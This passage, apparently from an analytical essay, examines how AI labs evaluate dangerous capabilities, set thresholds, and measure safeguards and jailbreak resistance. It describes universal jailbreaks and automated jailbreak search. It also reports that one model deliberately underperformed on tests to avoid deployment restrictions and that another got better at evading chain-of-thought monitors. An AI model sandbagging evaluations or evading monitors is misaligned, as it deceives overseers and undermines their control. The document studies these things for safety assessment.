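The High rating does not depend on who is right, because OpenAI already rated GPT-6 Astra High and nobody found that its successor had become much weaker. The dispute matters more for the Critical threshold. If Sequitur is right, the model may have moved closer to that threshold while OpenAI's scores stayed almost flat, so those scores don't prove that it hasn't. The weight Sequitur's result deserves depends on how large the improvement was, whether the tasks resembled those in OpenAI's definition of Critical, and whether both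 models were tested under the same conditions.

### Why ruling out is harder than ruling in

If a model completes a dangerous task, the testers know it can do that task, but if it fails, they know only that it failed with the prompts, tools and time they gave it. Barnett and Thiergart therefore argue that tests can establish a lower bound on a model's abilities but not an upper bound.

The main example is CyberSecEval 2, a test Meta developed. GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the flaws in one category. Researchers on the Naptime project then gave the same model better tools, and it exploited 71% in a single attempt and 100% with several attempts. Stein-Perlman also cites a jump from 5% to 100% on a test by Meta. He adds that the model did not have dangerous hacking abilities, but that Meta's argument for saying so was wrong.

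A small calculation shows how much depends on elicitation. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a model has a dangerous ability, and a model without it always fails the test. If the model passes, it certainly has the ability. If it fails, the remaining chance is

0.3 × (1 − *e*) / (1 − 0.3 × *e*),

where *e* is the probability that the testers would have brought out the ability if it was there. With *e* at 50%, a failure lowers the chance from 30% to only 18%. With *e* at 95%, it lowers it to 2%.

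But nobody knows *e*. Barnett and Thiergart say there is no principled way to tell whether testers have seen the best a model can do, since more training or better tools might let it succeed where it had failed. A model might also pick up a missing skill from material in the conversation. Even a model that barely fails every part of a dangerous task could therefore complete the whole task with the right help.

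Barnett and Thiergart are less pessimistic about deliberate misuse. A company only needs to know what an attacker could get a model to do, not everything the model could ever do. In principle, if testers who are better than any likely attacker can't get a dangerous ability out of the model, that is good evidence that an attacker couldn't either. Testers can have advantages that attackers lack, such as a version of the model that never refuses and the ability to retrain it. But those advantages disappear if someone steals the weights or the company publishes them, and testers may not match a government with its own specialists. Barnett and Thiergart also think it extremely likely that current tests miss important abilities or ways of attacking.

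A company can rule out a threshold about novices more easily than one about experts, because a novice is unlikely to get more out of a model than the company's specialists can. But a novice can copy someone else's method, so the company also has to consider techniques that skilled users might publish after the release.

Testers can treat their results as lower bounds, as AISI does. A lower bound above the threshold justifies "crossed", and one close to the threshold can justify "cannot rule out". To conclude "not crossed", a company also has to argue that its testers would have found the ability if the model had it. Barnett and Thiergart agree that lower bounds are useful for deciding on safeguards, but point out that the safeguards then have to protect against more than the tests showed, by an unknown amount.

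In an August 2026 update on GPT-5.6, OpenAI said it tests capabilities at maximum reasoning effort "to get an upper bound". That is reasonable if it means only that the model usually won't do better with less reasoning. But a "not crossed" verdict also requires an upper bound on what the model could do with better tools or further training, which these tests don't provide.

### Correcting the record

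Some published scores are wrong. On 30 October 2026, OpenAI corrected a score in the Astra card from SecureBio's test of highly specialised biology. According to Infobae, the score fell from 61.6% to 59.2% because Astra had been able to search the web during the test and the comparison models had not. GPT-6.2 Astra scored lower than its predecessor on the same test, so the old figure made the decline look 2.4 points smaller.

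The correction did not change Astra's rating. If OpenAI had published only the rating, outsiders would never have known about the mistake.

Companies sometimes revise scores for reasons other than correcting errors. Fortune reported in September that OpenAI had quietly raised some of Astra's scores around the launch. Some experts wondered whether it had rerun tests under different conditions until the numbers improved, a practice known as "benchmaxxing". Reuel and Hardy said a company can do this very quickly and that it helps with marketing.

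A change log makes it easier to tell the two apart if it gives the old score, the new score and the reason for the change. OpenAI's log for the Astra card doesn't always include all three. On 22 September, the company noted that it had revised Astra's results on HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, because of a misconfiguration. The entry gives neither the old scores nor the new ones, so readers need a saved copy of the earlier card to see how large the error was.

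## What a threshold statement leaves unsaid about safeguards

The Critical label that OpenAI gave Astra describes what the model could do without safeguards, so it would still be correct if the company switched off every filter. A "not crossed" verdict also leaves out the quality of the safeguards, because a company can reach it with excellent ones, poor ones or none.

Companies measure ability in ways that remove the effect of safeguards from the score. Testers either use a version of the model that doesn't refuse or count refusals as correct answers, so nobody can tell from the verdict what effect the safeguards have.

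OpenAI's biology results show how much protection can vary between models that receive the same verdict. In September 2026, OpenAI extended the Astra card to cover two cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and included results from a test of *jailbreaks*, which are prompts or techniques that get a model to give help it should refuse. OpenAI had attacker models write a fixed set of jailbreaks and counted how often each model still refused.

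| Model | Verdict in biology | Severe biological requests refused under attack |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Treated as High | 10.3% |
| GPT-6 Luna | Treated as High | 73.0% |
| GPT-6 Sol | Treated as High | 81.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Treated as High | 98.2% |

Luna failed in 27% of these attacks, about 15 times as often as Astra. The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol overstates its weakness, because OpenAI built the attacks to beat its earlier models. OpenAI also ran the test without the filters it uses in public deployment, so the differences may be smaller for customers. But someone who knew only that OpenAI treated all four models as High would have no reason to suspect any difference.

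If a company reports that a model has crossed a threshold, readers can at least infer that the company's framework now requires safeguards. They can't infer that the company has even tested any safeguards if it reports that the threshold has not been crossed.

### Four combinations of ability and refusal

Bowen and colleagues found that companies rarely reported on a model both with and without its safeguards. They argue that decisions about release need both results. Together the results give four cases, and the table shows what each implies for publishing the weights and for providing access through an API, an online interface that lets customers use a model without having its weights.

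| Ability without safeguards | Response to dangerous requests | Access through an API | Publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not dangerous | Reliably refuses | Likely safe | Likely safe |
| Not dangerous | Often complies | May be safe, but the company needs better safeguards before it releases a more capable model | May be safe |
| Dangerous | Reliably refuses | May be safe with restrictions | Unsafe |
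| Dangerous | Often complies | Unsafe until the company has stronger safeguards | Unsafe |

Whether it is safe to publish a model's weights depends almost entirely on what the model can do, because anyone who has the weights can retrain it. Bowen and colleagues showed that little of a model's refusal training survives such retraining. They lightly retrained several of Meta's Llama 3 models to be helpful in all cases, then compared them with the originals on chemistry questions and a set of dangerous requests.

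| Model | Chemistry questions correct, before and after | Dangerous requests refused, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54%, 52% | 80%, 8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 64%, 64% | 46%, 8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66%, 66% | 64%, 21% |

Retraining left the models' chemistry knowledge intact but made them refuse far less often. A developer could instead leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it. In October 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that this worked well for open-weight models of proteins, but that the protection might not survive retraining.

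Good refusals protect against misuse much better when a company offers its model through an API, because the company keeps control of the weights and can watch for misuse. They are still not enough for a dangerous model. Some companies let customers retrain a model through the API, which can undo its refusals. Bowen and colleagues would allow this for a dangerous model only with highly reliable safeguards. The company also has to protect the weights from theft.

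A threshold statement reduces the four cases to two, "crossed" and "not crossed". It leaves open whether the company should release the model at all if the threshold was crossed, and how much work the safeguards need before the company's next model if it was not.

### An experiment on four older models

In early 2025 Bowen and colleagues applied these cases to o1, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which newer models have since replaced. They estimated ability from WMDP-Chem, the set of multiple-choice chemistry questions described earlier. The models almost never refused these questions, so their accuracy is a lower bound on what they could do without safeguards.

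They measured compliance with the 39 dangerous requests based on those questions, using an automated tool, StrongREJECT, to grade the answers.

The researchers sorted the models twice, first on the assumption that accuracy above 60% is dangerous and then with the bar at 80%.

| Model | Accuracy | Compliance | With the bar at 60% | With the bar at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | About 50% | Dangerous, weak refusal | Not dangerous, weak refusal |
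| o1 | 70–75% | 10–15% | Dangerous, strong refusal | Not dangerous, strong refusal |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | About 55% | 10–15% | Not dangerous, strong refusal | Not dangerous, strong refusal |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | About 45% | 10–15% | Not dangerous, strong refusal | Not dangerous, strong refusal |

If the threshold is 60%, OpenAI should not have released GPT-4o in any form without stronger safeguards. It could have offered o1 through an API, provided it kept the weights secure and prevented malicious retraining. Claude and Gemini might have been safe even with public weights. If the threshold is 80%, all four models might have been fit for release.

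GPT-4o's refusals are weak wherever the capability threshold is set. If a company had tested only capability, with the threshold at 80%, it would have reported "not crossed" for all four models, and readers would not have learned that GPT-4o complied with half of the dangerous requests.

Bowen and colleagues rightly presented the numbers as an illustration, not a safety assessment. With 39 requests, a compliance rate of 50% has a standard error of eight percentage points. The gap between GPT-4o and the other models is too large to be due to chance, but the difference between 10% and 15% is about two requests. GPT-4o also wrote the requests, and may have been more likely to comply with its own phrasing.

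The measure of ability is even weaker, because it relies on multiple-choice questions and nobody has shown that scoring 60% or 80% on this test corresponds to real danger. If 60% were the right threshold, the two larger Llama models would count as dangerous, and Meta had already published their weights.

"Strong refusal" has a narrow meaning in this experiment too. The researchers did not try to get around the models' safeguards, so a low compliance rate shows only how a model responded to direct requests. Bowen and colleagues recommend further tests of whether an attacker could get past the refusals.

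### Is one good argument enough?

A company might object that it doesn't need all these tests. Safety engineers often use a *safety case*, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use, and one convincing argument is enough. The company could argue that its model can't help anyone make a weapon, so it doesn't matter whether the model refuses to try. The UK AI Security Institute published a template for this kind of *inability argument*, applied to cyberattacks, in November 2024. The company could instead argue that its model reliably refuses, in which case the model's underlying ability matters less.

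In their survey, Bowen and colleagues saw Anthropic relying mainly on inability and Google on refusals.

The objection is strong when applied to releasing a single model. Testers are scarce, and testing a harmless model's refusals leaves them less time to check that it is harmless. Bowen and colleagues largely accept this, since they agree that a model with weak refusals and no dangerous abilities may be safe to release.

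They reply that safety tests should also help companies and governments plan. A company can use a harmless model to find out that its safeguards don't work, while the failure does no harm, provided the safeguards carry over to later models. There may be little time to fix them, since OpenAI's models went from "on the cusp" to High within months in 2025. A company that started testing its refusals only after a "crossed" verdict would have to find and fix any weakness under pressure to release.

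Another weakness of the inability argument is that testers may have missed an ability the model has. The safeguards would then be the only protection left, and a company that relied on inability alone wouldn't know how well they work.

Companies can partly accommodate this objection by testing a harmless model's refusals less thoroughly than a dangerous model's. A few hundred requests would have been enough to reveal a compliance rate like GPT-4o's.

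### "Sufficient" is also a threshold statement

In the GPT-5.6 card of July 2026, OpenAI wrote that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the associated risks". In September it wrote that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". Both statements have the same form as a judgment about whether a model has reached a capability threshold. OpenAI compares its evidence with a level of risk it considers acceptable and reports which side the model is on. Readers don't learn how far the safeguards exceed the minimum.

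Readers learn even less from a statement that safeguards are sufficient than from one about ability. OpenAI's framework requires adequate safeguards before it releases a model at High or above, so the company would not release one and call its safeguards insufficient. Anyone who knows the framework can infer the verdict from the release. An unfavourable verdict would show up as a delay, and OpenAI did hold back parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened the protections.

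The two verdicts sound alike, but the safeguards behind them performed very differently. In the cybersecurity jailbreak test, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% of attacks and Astra refused 91.5%. Both verdicts could still be right, because Astra is better at hacking and so needs stronger safeguards to bring the remaining risk down to the same level. But OpenAI has not said how much stronger those safeguards need to be. It gave cut-offs for its main tests of biology ability but none for its refusal scores.

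The decision on Astra drew on an internal Safeguards Report. The card contains a public summary that omits details OpenAI thinks could help attackers. This is a better reason for secrecy than most companies have for withholding an ability score, because an exact account of what a filter misses is close to instructions for getting past it. That reason doesn't apply to total refusal rates, which OpenAI does publish.

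How much readers learn about the safeguards again depends on which document they read. In its announcement of 1 September, OpenAI gave the scores of 91.5% and 59% but did not mention that it had designed the attacks to beat earlier models. Two days later, in its short safety overview, OpenAI wrote only that Astra was "significantly more robust to jailbreaks". The full card includes the scores, their margins of error and the explanation of how the attacks were designed.

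Some seemingly informative figures don't show how much harmful activity safeguards stop. OpenAI wrote that GPT-5.6 Sol's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of previous models. If the older safeguards had blocked 1% of it, the new ones would block about 10% and let through the other 90%.

### How testers measure safeguards

Companies and outside testers use several measures, and each leaves a different question open.

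| What testers measure | Published result | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Safe responses to severe biological requests | 94.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 99.8% for Astra | How the model copes with a determined attacker |
| Refusals under a fixed set of cyber attacks | 59.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 91.5% for Astra | How it copes with new attacks |
| Share of high-risk material that the monitoring system catches | For GPT-5.6, 94.8% in biology and 80.6% in cybersecurity | Whether the monitor and the model fail on the same requests |
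| Hacking tasks completed with one jailbreak while the safeguards are on | For GPT-5.6, 10% at first and 0% after changes | Whether other jailbreaks work |
| Expert time needed to find a jailbreak that works on many kinds of request | From minutes to several hours between two models | How quickly other attackers would find one |

OpenAI uses several layers of protection. The model may refuse, and if it doesn't, a monitor may block its answer. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the model gave an unsafe response to 5.7% of severe biological requests, and the monitor missed 5.2% of what it should have caught. If the two failed independently, an unsafe answer would get through about 0.3% of the time (0.057 × 0.052). If the monitor's misses all fell on the requests that the model also got wrong, the figure would be 5.2%, about 17 times higher. (OpenAI used different examples for the two tests, so this is only a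 rough guide.)

OpenAI trains the refusals and the monitors separately to make shared failures less likely. But attackers will look for a jailbreak that defeats both, so readers need results for the whole system under attack as well as for each layer.

Testers also disagree about what a model should refuse. SecureBio has its own test of biological requests, BioTIER, and its results for the same two models look much worse than OpenAI's.

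| Tester | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Change in failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, severe requests | 94.3% safe | 99.8% safe | Down by more than 95% |
| SecureBio, requests it thinks a model should refuse | 66.2% refused | 82.9% refused | Down by about half |

Both testers found an improvement, but one found that failures almost disappeared and the other found that they only halved. One possible reason for the difference is that SecureBio wants refusals in cases where OpenAI's policy allows an answer. SecureBio has also pointed out that answers counted as failures can vary widely in how dangerous they are, so a refusal rate of 82.9% does not mean that Astra gave serious help with the other 17.1%.

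A refusal rate is hard to judge without knowing how often the model also refuses harmless requests, since a model that refused everything would score 100%. In SecureBio's test, Astra refused 4.7% of harmless requests, nearly five times the 1% that GPT-5.6 Sol refused.

The strength of the safeguards also depends on the user's level of access. With ordinary access, Astra completed 2.4% of requests to write a demonstration attack on a known type of flaw. With the access that OpenAI gives approved security professionals through Daybreak Blue, it completed 92%. This difference is deliberate, because defenders need to check which flaws are exploitable. But it means that a claim that Astra's safeguards are sufficient covers two very different configurations, and whether the claim is true for the more permissive one depends on how well OpenAI vets its customers. OpenAI's list of threats includes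 attackers who take over a trusted account.

Safeguard coverage also varies by product. OpenAI added a monitor to Astra that can stop the model when it acts against its user's intentions. For some API requests, the monitor can raise an alert but can't pause the conversation automatically.

### What no failures in 300 attempts proves

Suppose a company makes 300 independent attempts to get dangerous help from a model, and all of them fail. If each attempt had a 1% chance of success, the company would still see no successes about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰). So if it reports that its safeguards hold, it has shown, at the usual 95% confidence level, only that the safeguards fail in no more than about 1% of such attempts.

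After *n* attempts without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is roughly 3/*n*. To show that the safeguards fail less than once in 10,000 attempts, the company would need about 30,000 attempts without a failure.

Attackers can try more than once. If a safeguard fails 1% of the time, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

The 300 attempts are less reassuring because real attacks aren't independent. If the company's testers had ten ideas and tried 30 variations of each, all the variations of an idea might succeed or fail together. The test would then be closer to ten attempts than to 300, and ten failed attempts are compatible with a safeguard failure rate of up to 26%. Real attackers also learn from each refusal and change their approach, so their hundredth attempt may be much better than their first.

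OpenAI tries to account for this by testing the model against attackers that adapt during a conversation. It counts the model as successful only if none of *n* attempts gets unsafe help, and it plots how the model's success rate falls as *n* grows. A curve like this is more useful than a single refusal rate because it shows how much an attacker gains by persisting. Astra did better than earlier models against attackers unlike those in its training.

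The need for repeated attempts can also help the defender. OpenAI thinks someone making a biological weapon would need repeated, tailored help with many steps, so it worries less about a single unsafe answer. If an attacker needed help with 20 steps, and each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, they would need about 2,000 attempts on average. That would give OpenAI many chances to notice them and ban the account.

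That protection disappears if the attacker finds a *universal jailbreak*, one that works across many different requests without being redesigned, because they then have to get past the safeguards only once. This is why OpenAI and outside testers concentrate on universal jailbreaks. An average refusal rate can therefore be a poor guide to the risk, since a model that refuses 99.9% of attacks is still badly protected if the remaining 0.1% includes a universal jailbreak.

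### How long the safeguards hold

OpenAI ran automated searches for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, using more than 700,000 hours of computing on a standard AI chip. It tested the best one on CyberGym, a set of hacking tasks. With blocking switched off, the jailbroken model succeeded in 83.0% of tasks, against 83.6% for the model without the jailbreak, so the jailbreak barely reduced its ability. With the safeguards on, the jailbroken model's success rate was 10% at first and fell to zero after OpenAI made changes.

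The zero applies to that one jailbreak. AISI tested the same safeguards over several rounds and reported the problems it found so that OpenAI could fix them. In every round up to the launch, it found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity, often within hours, including some that let the model carry out long hacking tasks. OpenAI worked to block each one, but AISI expected to find more like them with further testing. OpenAI published these findings in the same card where it called the safeguards sufficient.

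Unlike real attackers, AISI's testers could see the exact wording of OpenAI's policies and the monitor's reasoning and verdicts as they worked. An outsider would probably need longer, though nobody has published how much longer.

For Astra, four private organisations with similar privileges found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one. OpenAI's own searches found new jailbreaks that got the model to help with attacks, and the company added further protections in response. The card's section on jailbreak testing has no result from AISI, so readers can't compare Astra with GPT-5.6 on the test that GPT-5.6 kept failing.

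The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) prefers to measure safeguards by the expert time needed to defeat them. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compared two models released six months apart and found that the newer one took about 40 times as long to jailbreak for biological misuse. The British government's summary, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, describes this as a rise from minutes to several hours. AISI found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, and protection varied by model and type of request.

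The time needed to find a jailbreak is easier to interpret than a refusal rate, since it shows how long the safeguards would delay an attacker. Several hours would put off a casual user, but would hardly deter a group prepared to spend months on a weapon. The figure is also for an AISI expert. A novice might never find the jailbreak, or might copy it in minutes from someone who had.

Automation may make expert time a less useful measure of how hard safeguards are to break. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Where such a technique works, an attack depends more on computing power than on skilled labour, and testers would have to report both.

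## What a threshold statement leaves unsaid about the next model

Safeguards that hold today may not hold for the next model, partly because of automated attacks. The next model may also be more dangerous. A statement that a model has not crossed a threshold omits both the margin between its score and the cut-off and the rate at which scores are rising, which readers need to estimate when the company's models will cross it.

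### How soon models A and B would cross

Suppose a company tests two models, A and B, which solve 35 and 58 of 100 tasks. The threshold is 60, so the company reports "not crossed" for both. Suppose also that each release solves 12 more tasks than the one before.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Current model | 35 | 58 |
| First successor | 47 | 70 |
| Second successor | 59 | 82 |
| Third successor | 71 | 94 |

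B's line crosses the threshold with its first successor, and A's only with its third. If the company releases a model every four months, B's line will cross in four months and A's in a year.

The forecast for A is fragile, because its second successor would miss the cut-off by a single task. The rate is also less certain than either of the scores behind it. If A's predecessor solved 23 tasks, the gain of 12 has a standard error of √(4.2² + 4.8²), or 6.4 points, and a 95% interval from about zero to 25. At the top of that range, A's next successor would already be at the cut-off. At the bottom, A's successors would never get there. (The interval is narrower if both models took the same 100 tasks.)

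A straight-line forecast can't hold for long, because it would have B's fourth successor solving 106 tasks out of 100. Forecasters often assume instead that each release multiplies the odds of solving a task by the same factor, which gives a curve that flattens near the top. Going from 23 tasks to 35 multiplied A's odds by 1.8. If that continues, A's next two successors will solve 49 and 64 tasks, and the second will cross the threshold one release earlier than the straight line predicts.

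Both methods assume that the test stays the same, that testers elicit each model's ability equally well, and that no model underperforms on purpose. The last assumption is already doubtful. OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex card includes findings by Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, that the model sometimes deliberately underperformed on questions about subjects such as biology. In some cases it reasoned explicitly about avoiding restrictions on its deployment. If later models do this more often, the measured rate will be too low.

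### OpenAI's path to Critical in cybersecurity

OpenAI's cybersecurity verdicts show how much warning readers get in practice. A model reaches High in this category if it removes an existing obstacle to large-scale cyberattacks. It could do so by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in real attacks.

| Date | Model | OpenAI's verdict |
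|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | GPT-5-Codex | Not High |
| November 2025 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Not High |
| 18 December 2025 | GPT-5.2-Codex | Not High |
| 5 February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | Treated as High for precaution |
| 9 July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | Treated as High |
| 7 August 2026 | Astra | Cannot rule out Critical |
| 1 September 2026 | Astra | Critical |

Only seven weeks separated the last "not High" from the first "High", and less than seven months later a model was at Critical.

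Someone who read only OpenAI's threshold verdicts would have had little reason to expect its models to improve so quickly at hacking challenges. OpenAI wrote that GPT-5-Codex had stronger cybersecurity capabilities than its predecessors but did not reach the High threshold. Three months later, it used the same sentence for GPT-5.2-Codex. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) reports that scores on "capture the flag" hacking challenges rose from 27% for GPT-5 in August to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November.

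A rating of High gave just as little information about whether a later model would reach Critical. OpenAI rated GPT-5.3-Codex High in February and GPT-5.6 High in July. Four weeks after the July rating, it could not rule out that Astra was at Critical.

### What the December warning added

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) also included a forecast that models would cross the High threshold "in the near future". Seven weeks later, the company treated one as High.

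But OpenAI had already published the same warning with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November, and GPT-5.2-Codex did not cross the threshold. Readers knew to expect a model that would, but not whether it would take one release or five. If OpenAI had repeated the warning with every model for two years, it would not have helped them.

On 10 December OpenAI said, more usefully, that it was planning and evaluating as though each new model could reach High. Customers and security teams could act on that without knowing the date. It was also a commitment that outsiders could ask the company about later.

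On 7 August, OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out Critical for a model it had already built. This warning gave the public less than four weeks' notice before the formal verdict, but it was much more specific than "in the near future".

### Would the scores have been a better guide?

The scores were better evidence of the rate, but readers could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion from them. Between August and November, the capture-the-flag score rose by 49 points. At that pace it would have reached 100% around the new year, close to the date of the High verdict. A reader who predicted the verdict this way would have been right about the date only by luck, because OpenAI considered excellent results on all three of its main cybersecurity tests necessary for High but not sufficient.

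Capture-the-flag scores also stopped rising just before the High threshold was crossed. In December, OpenAI described three successive jumps on one of its core cybersecurity tests, apparently this one, but GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model treated as High, only matched its predecessor.

| Test | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional capture the flag | 76% | Higher | Same as GPT-5.2-Codex |
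| CVE-Bench (attacks on flawed web applications) | Slightly lower than GPT-5.2-Codex | 87% | 90% |
| Cyber Range, the 11 scenarios used in December | 82% | 73% | 91% |
| Cyber Range, the 15 scenarios used in February | 60% | 53% | 80% |

In Cyber Range, a model has to carry out a whole attack on a simulated network. OpenAI counted a scenario as passed if the model succeeded in at least one of 16 attempts. By December, the score had fallen from 82% to 73% between two releases, a difference of one scenario out of 11. That drop is little evidence that progress had stalled, because a model with a 5% chance of success on each attempt would fail all 16 about 44% of the time.

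Comparing the main figures in the two cards would have misled readers too. The December card gives 72.7% for GPT-5.2-Codex and the February card gives 80% for GPT-5.3-Codex, a modest gain. But OpenAI had added four scenarios that both older Codex models failed. On the same 15 scenarios, the gain was 27 points. (The 91% in the table comes from counting GPT-5.3-Codex's passes on the original 11. OpenAI had also closed an unintended route that GPT-5.2-Codex used to pass one of them.)

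In December, GPT-5.2-Codex scored 87% on CVE-Bench, which OpenAI used to measure consistency because an attacker who makes occasional mistakes is more likely to get caught. OpenAI judged that this score did not reach its threshold and, in February, that 90% did. If the cut-off stayed the same, GPT-5.2-Codex was at most about three points below it. OpenAI ran 34 challenges three times each, so three points is about three attempts out of 102. If the attempts were independent, two equally capable models would differ by at least that much about half the time.

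OpenAI gave no number for the cut-off when it discussed the December result, so readers had a score but could not work out how far it was from the cut-off. If OpenAI had written "87%, with a cut-off of 90%", readers would have known that the next release could easily cross it.

Irregular's outside tests gave even less sign of the change. GPT-5.3-Codex did no better than GPT-5.2-Thinking, an earlier model that OpenAI had not treated as High, in any of the three categories of challenge:

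| Irregular's challenges | GPT-5.2-Thinking | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on simulated networks | 100% | 68% | 86% |
| Finding and exploiting flaws | 80% | 75% | 72% |
| Evading detection | 53% | 52% | 53% |

Irregular ran the older models with different software, which may explain some of the differences. Neither Codex model solved anything on a harder test of multi-stage attacks.

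OpenAI's warning was probably the best guide to the next model available in December. The company knew its own cut-offs and which models it was training, neither of which appeared in any table of past scores. Readers had to take the warning on trust, but the scores let them see that it was plausible.

OpenAI credited part of GPT-5.2-Codex's improvement at capture the flag to *compaction*, a method that lets a model keep working on a long task after it has filled its working memory. A forecaster extrapolating from the earlier scores could not have known that such a method was coming, or that the next model would score no higher on the same test.

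### When there is no higher level

Critical is the highest rating on OpenAI's scale, so once a model reaches it, later ratings can't show further growth in capability. GPT-6 Cyber, a model for selected security teams, has the same rating as Astra. Business Today's *An AI model that can hack?* reports that GPT-6 Cyber outperformed Astra at finding flaws without access to the source code. Researchers used it to find 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox that Mozilla, the browser's developer, classed as high-severity. It also helped them develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the core of the Linux operating system, 588 of them previously unknown.

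Readers also can't assume that capability grows steadily from one model to the next while the label stays the same. For GPT-6.2 Astra, thezvi reports that the UK AI Security Institute placed the model at the frontier, while Irregular's results showed no improvement over the first Astra. He thought it was moderately more capable, and the label "Critical" is compatible with all three assessments.

OpenAI's duty is to make the risk sufficiently small, so a more capable model may need stronger safeguards even after an earlier one has reached the highest level. A company could reasonably argue that a scale meant to list duties needs no further level, because its strictest safeguards already apply. But without one, the company doesn't have to announce that more protection is due, as it does when a model crosses an existing threshold. It has to notice the need itself, and outsiders need scores to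 check whether it has.

The benchmark can saturate at the same time, as the original ExploitBench did with Astra. In biology, by contrast, OpenAI's models are still at High, so readers would learn something new from a future rating of Critical.

### Safety buffers and testing intervals

A company may set a warning line below its cut-off and start preparing safeguards when a model reaches that line. The gap between the two, called the *safety buffer*, has to be at least as large as the gain a model could make before the next test.

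In the invented example, a buffer of 12 points puts the warning line at 48. B is already past it. A's first successor would score 47 and trigger no warning. If the release after that gained 13 points instead of 12, it would reach 60, and the company would go from "no warning" to "crossed" in one step. A buffer the size of the average gain can fail this way when a model scores just below the warning line and the next release gains more than average.

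The company could allow for a gain of 25 points, the top of the interval calculated earlier. The warning line would then be at 35, which A has already reached. To guard against surprises, the company would therefore have to start work early on safeguards for a model that is probably two or three releases away.

A published warning line would also show readers roughly how close a model is to the threshold without revealing its score. If the line were at 48, the company could report A as "below the warning line" and B as "above the warning line but below the threshold", so readers could tell which model's successor to worry about.

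A buffer works only if the company tests often enough. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy required tests after every fourfold increase in *effective compute*, the computing power used in training, adjusted for improvements in method, and also every three months to catch gains from better tools and further training. Google DeepMind's first framework set a goal of testing at every sixfold increase and after every three months of further training, with "early warning evaluations" to flag a model that might reach a critical level before the next round.

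Tying tests to compute makes sense when more compute is the main source of new ability. It works less well for methods like compaction, which can raise scores without a matching increase in compute. The three-month rule covers some of these cases, but OpenAI's cybersecurity verdict changed from "not High" to "High" in seven weeks.

In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had not followed its rules perfectly. It had completed one set of tests three days late. Some tests had also lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or choosing the best of several answers, though Anthropic believed the omission had made little difference.

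The delay was trivial, but weak elicitation is more serious because it uses up the buffer unnoticed. If better prompting would have raised A's score from 35 to 50, A was already past a warning line at 48 when the company reported that it was below.

Critics also disagreed with Anthropic about the purpose of its threshold for autonomous action. They had read it as the point at which Anthropic had to strengthen its safeguards, while Anthropic treated it as an early warning. The policy could be read either way. A reader told that a model is "below the line" therefore needs to know which line the company means and what it will do when a model reaches it.

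OpenAI now organises its tests around three stages of access: research in closed-off environments, use by employees, and release to customers (*Managing frontier AI risk*, 2026). The company evaluates the model and its safeguards at each stage and requires a safety review before the next. This puts a check just before more people can use the model, which is when a missed capability becomes more dangerous. But the model's capabilities can also grow a great deal within a stage, for example during a long training run, so these checks don't replace tests at regular intervals.

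With a large enough buffer, OpenAI would have had its stricter controls ready before it found that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold, and it might not have needed to pause work on the model.

### Safeguards do not always carry over

Both a model's ability and how reliably it refuses can change between releases. OpenAI's record doesn't support assuming that a company's next model will refuse as reliably as its last.

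| Model | Compared with | Resistance to jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Lower |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.4-Thinking | Slightly lower |
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Much higher |
| GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Lower at first, after which OpenAI changed the models' refusal boundaries |

OpenAI considered the decline in GPT-5.2-Codex acceptable because it did not intend the model for ordinary conversation. The entry for GPT-5.5 comes from thezvi's *GPT 5.5*, which describes the change as a slight regression.

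The GPT-6.2 regression is the most striking because it came right after a large improvement. In September, OpenAI presented Astra's refusals as a major advance over GPT-5.6 Sol's. By November, it had reported "regressions in jailbreak resistance" in both GPT-6.2 models, in a passage thezvi quotes. OpenAI responded by adjusting how the models refuse high-risk requests. Thezvi praised the company for reporting the problem plainly but thought the change had only partly fixed it.

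Making a model refuse a wider range of requests does not necessarily make it harder to jailbreak. An attacker has fewer ways to ask for help openly, but a trick that makes the model ignore its refusal boundary may still work. A wider boundary can also block more legitimate work. In addition to refusals, OpenAI planned to limit access to the version with fewer cybersecurity refusals to a smaller, separately approved group.

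Refusals are part of the model, so training that makes it better at other things can also make them weaker against attacks. Filters and monitors outside the model are easier to reuse, but they can be less effective on a new model. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors of its chain of thought in some tests, so an unchanged monitor could catch less.

A small decline in safeguards can matter more than a large gain in ability. Suppose B's safeguards let through 2% of attacks and its successor's let through 5%, while the share of tasks the models can solve rises from 58% to 70%. If these rates are independent, the chance that an attack gets past the safeguards and produces a correct solution rises from 1.2% to 3.5%, mostly because of the weaker safeguards.

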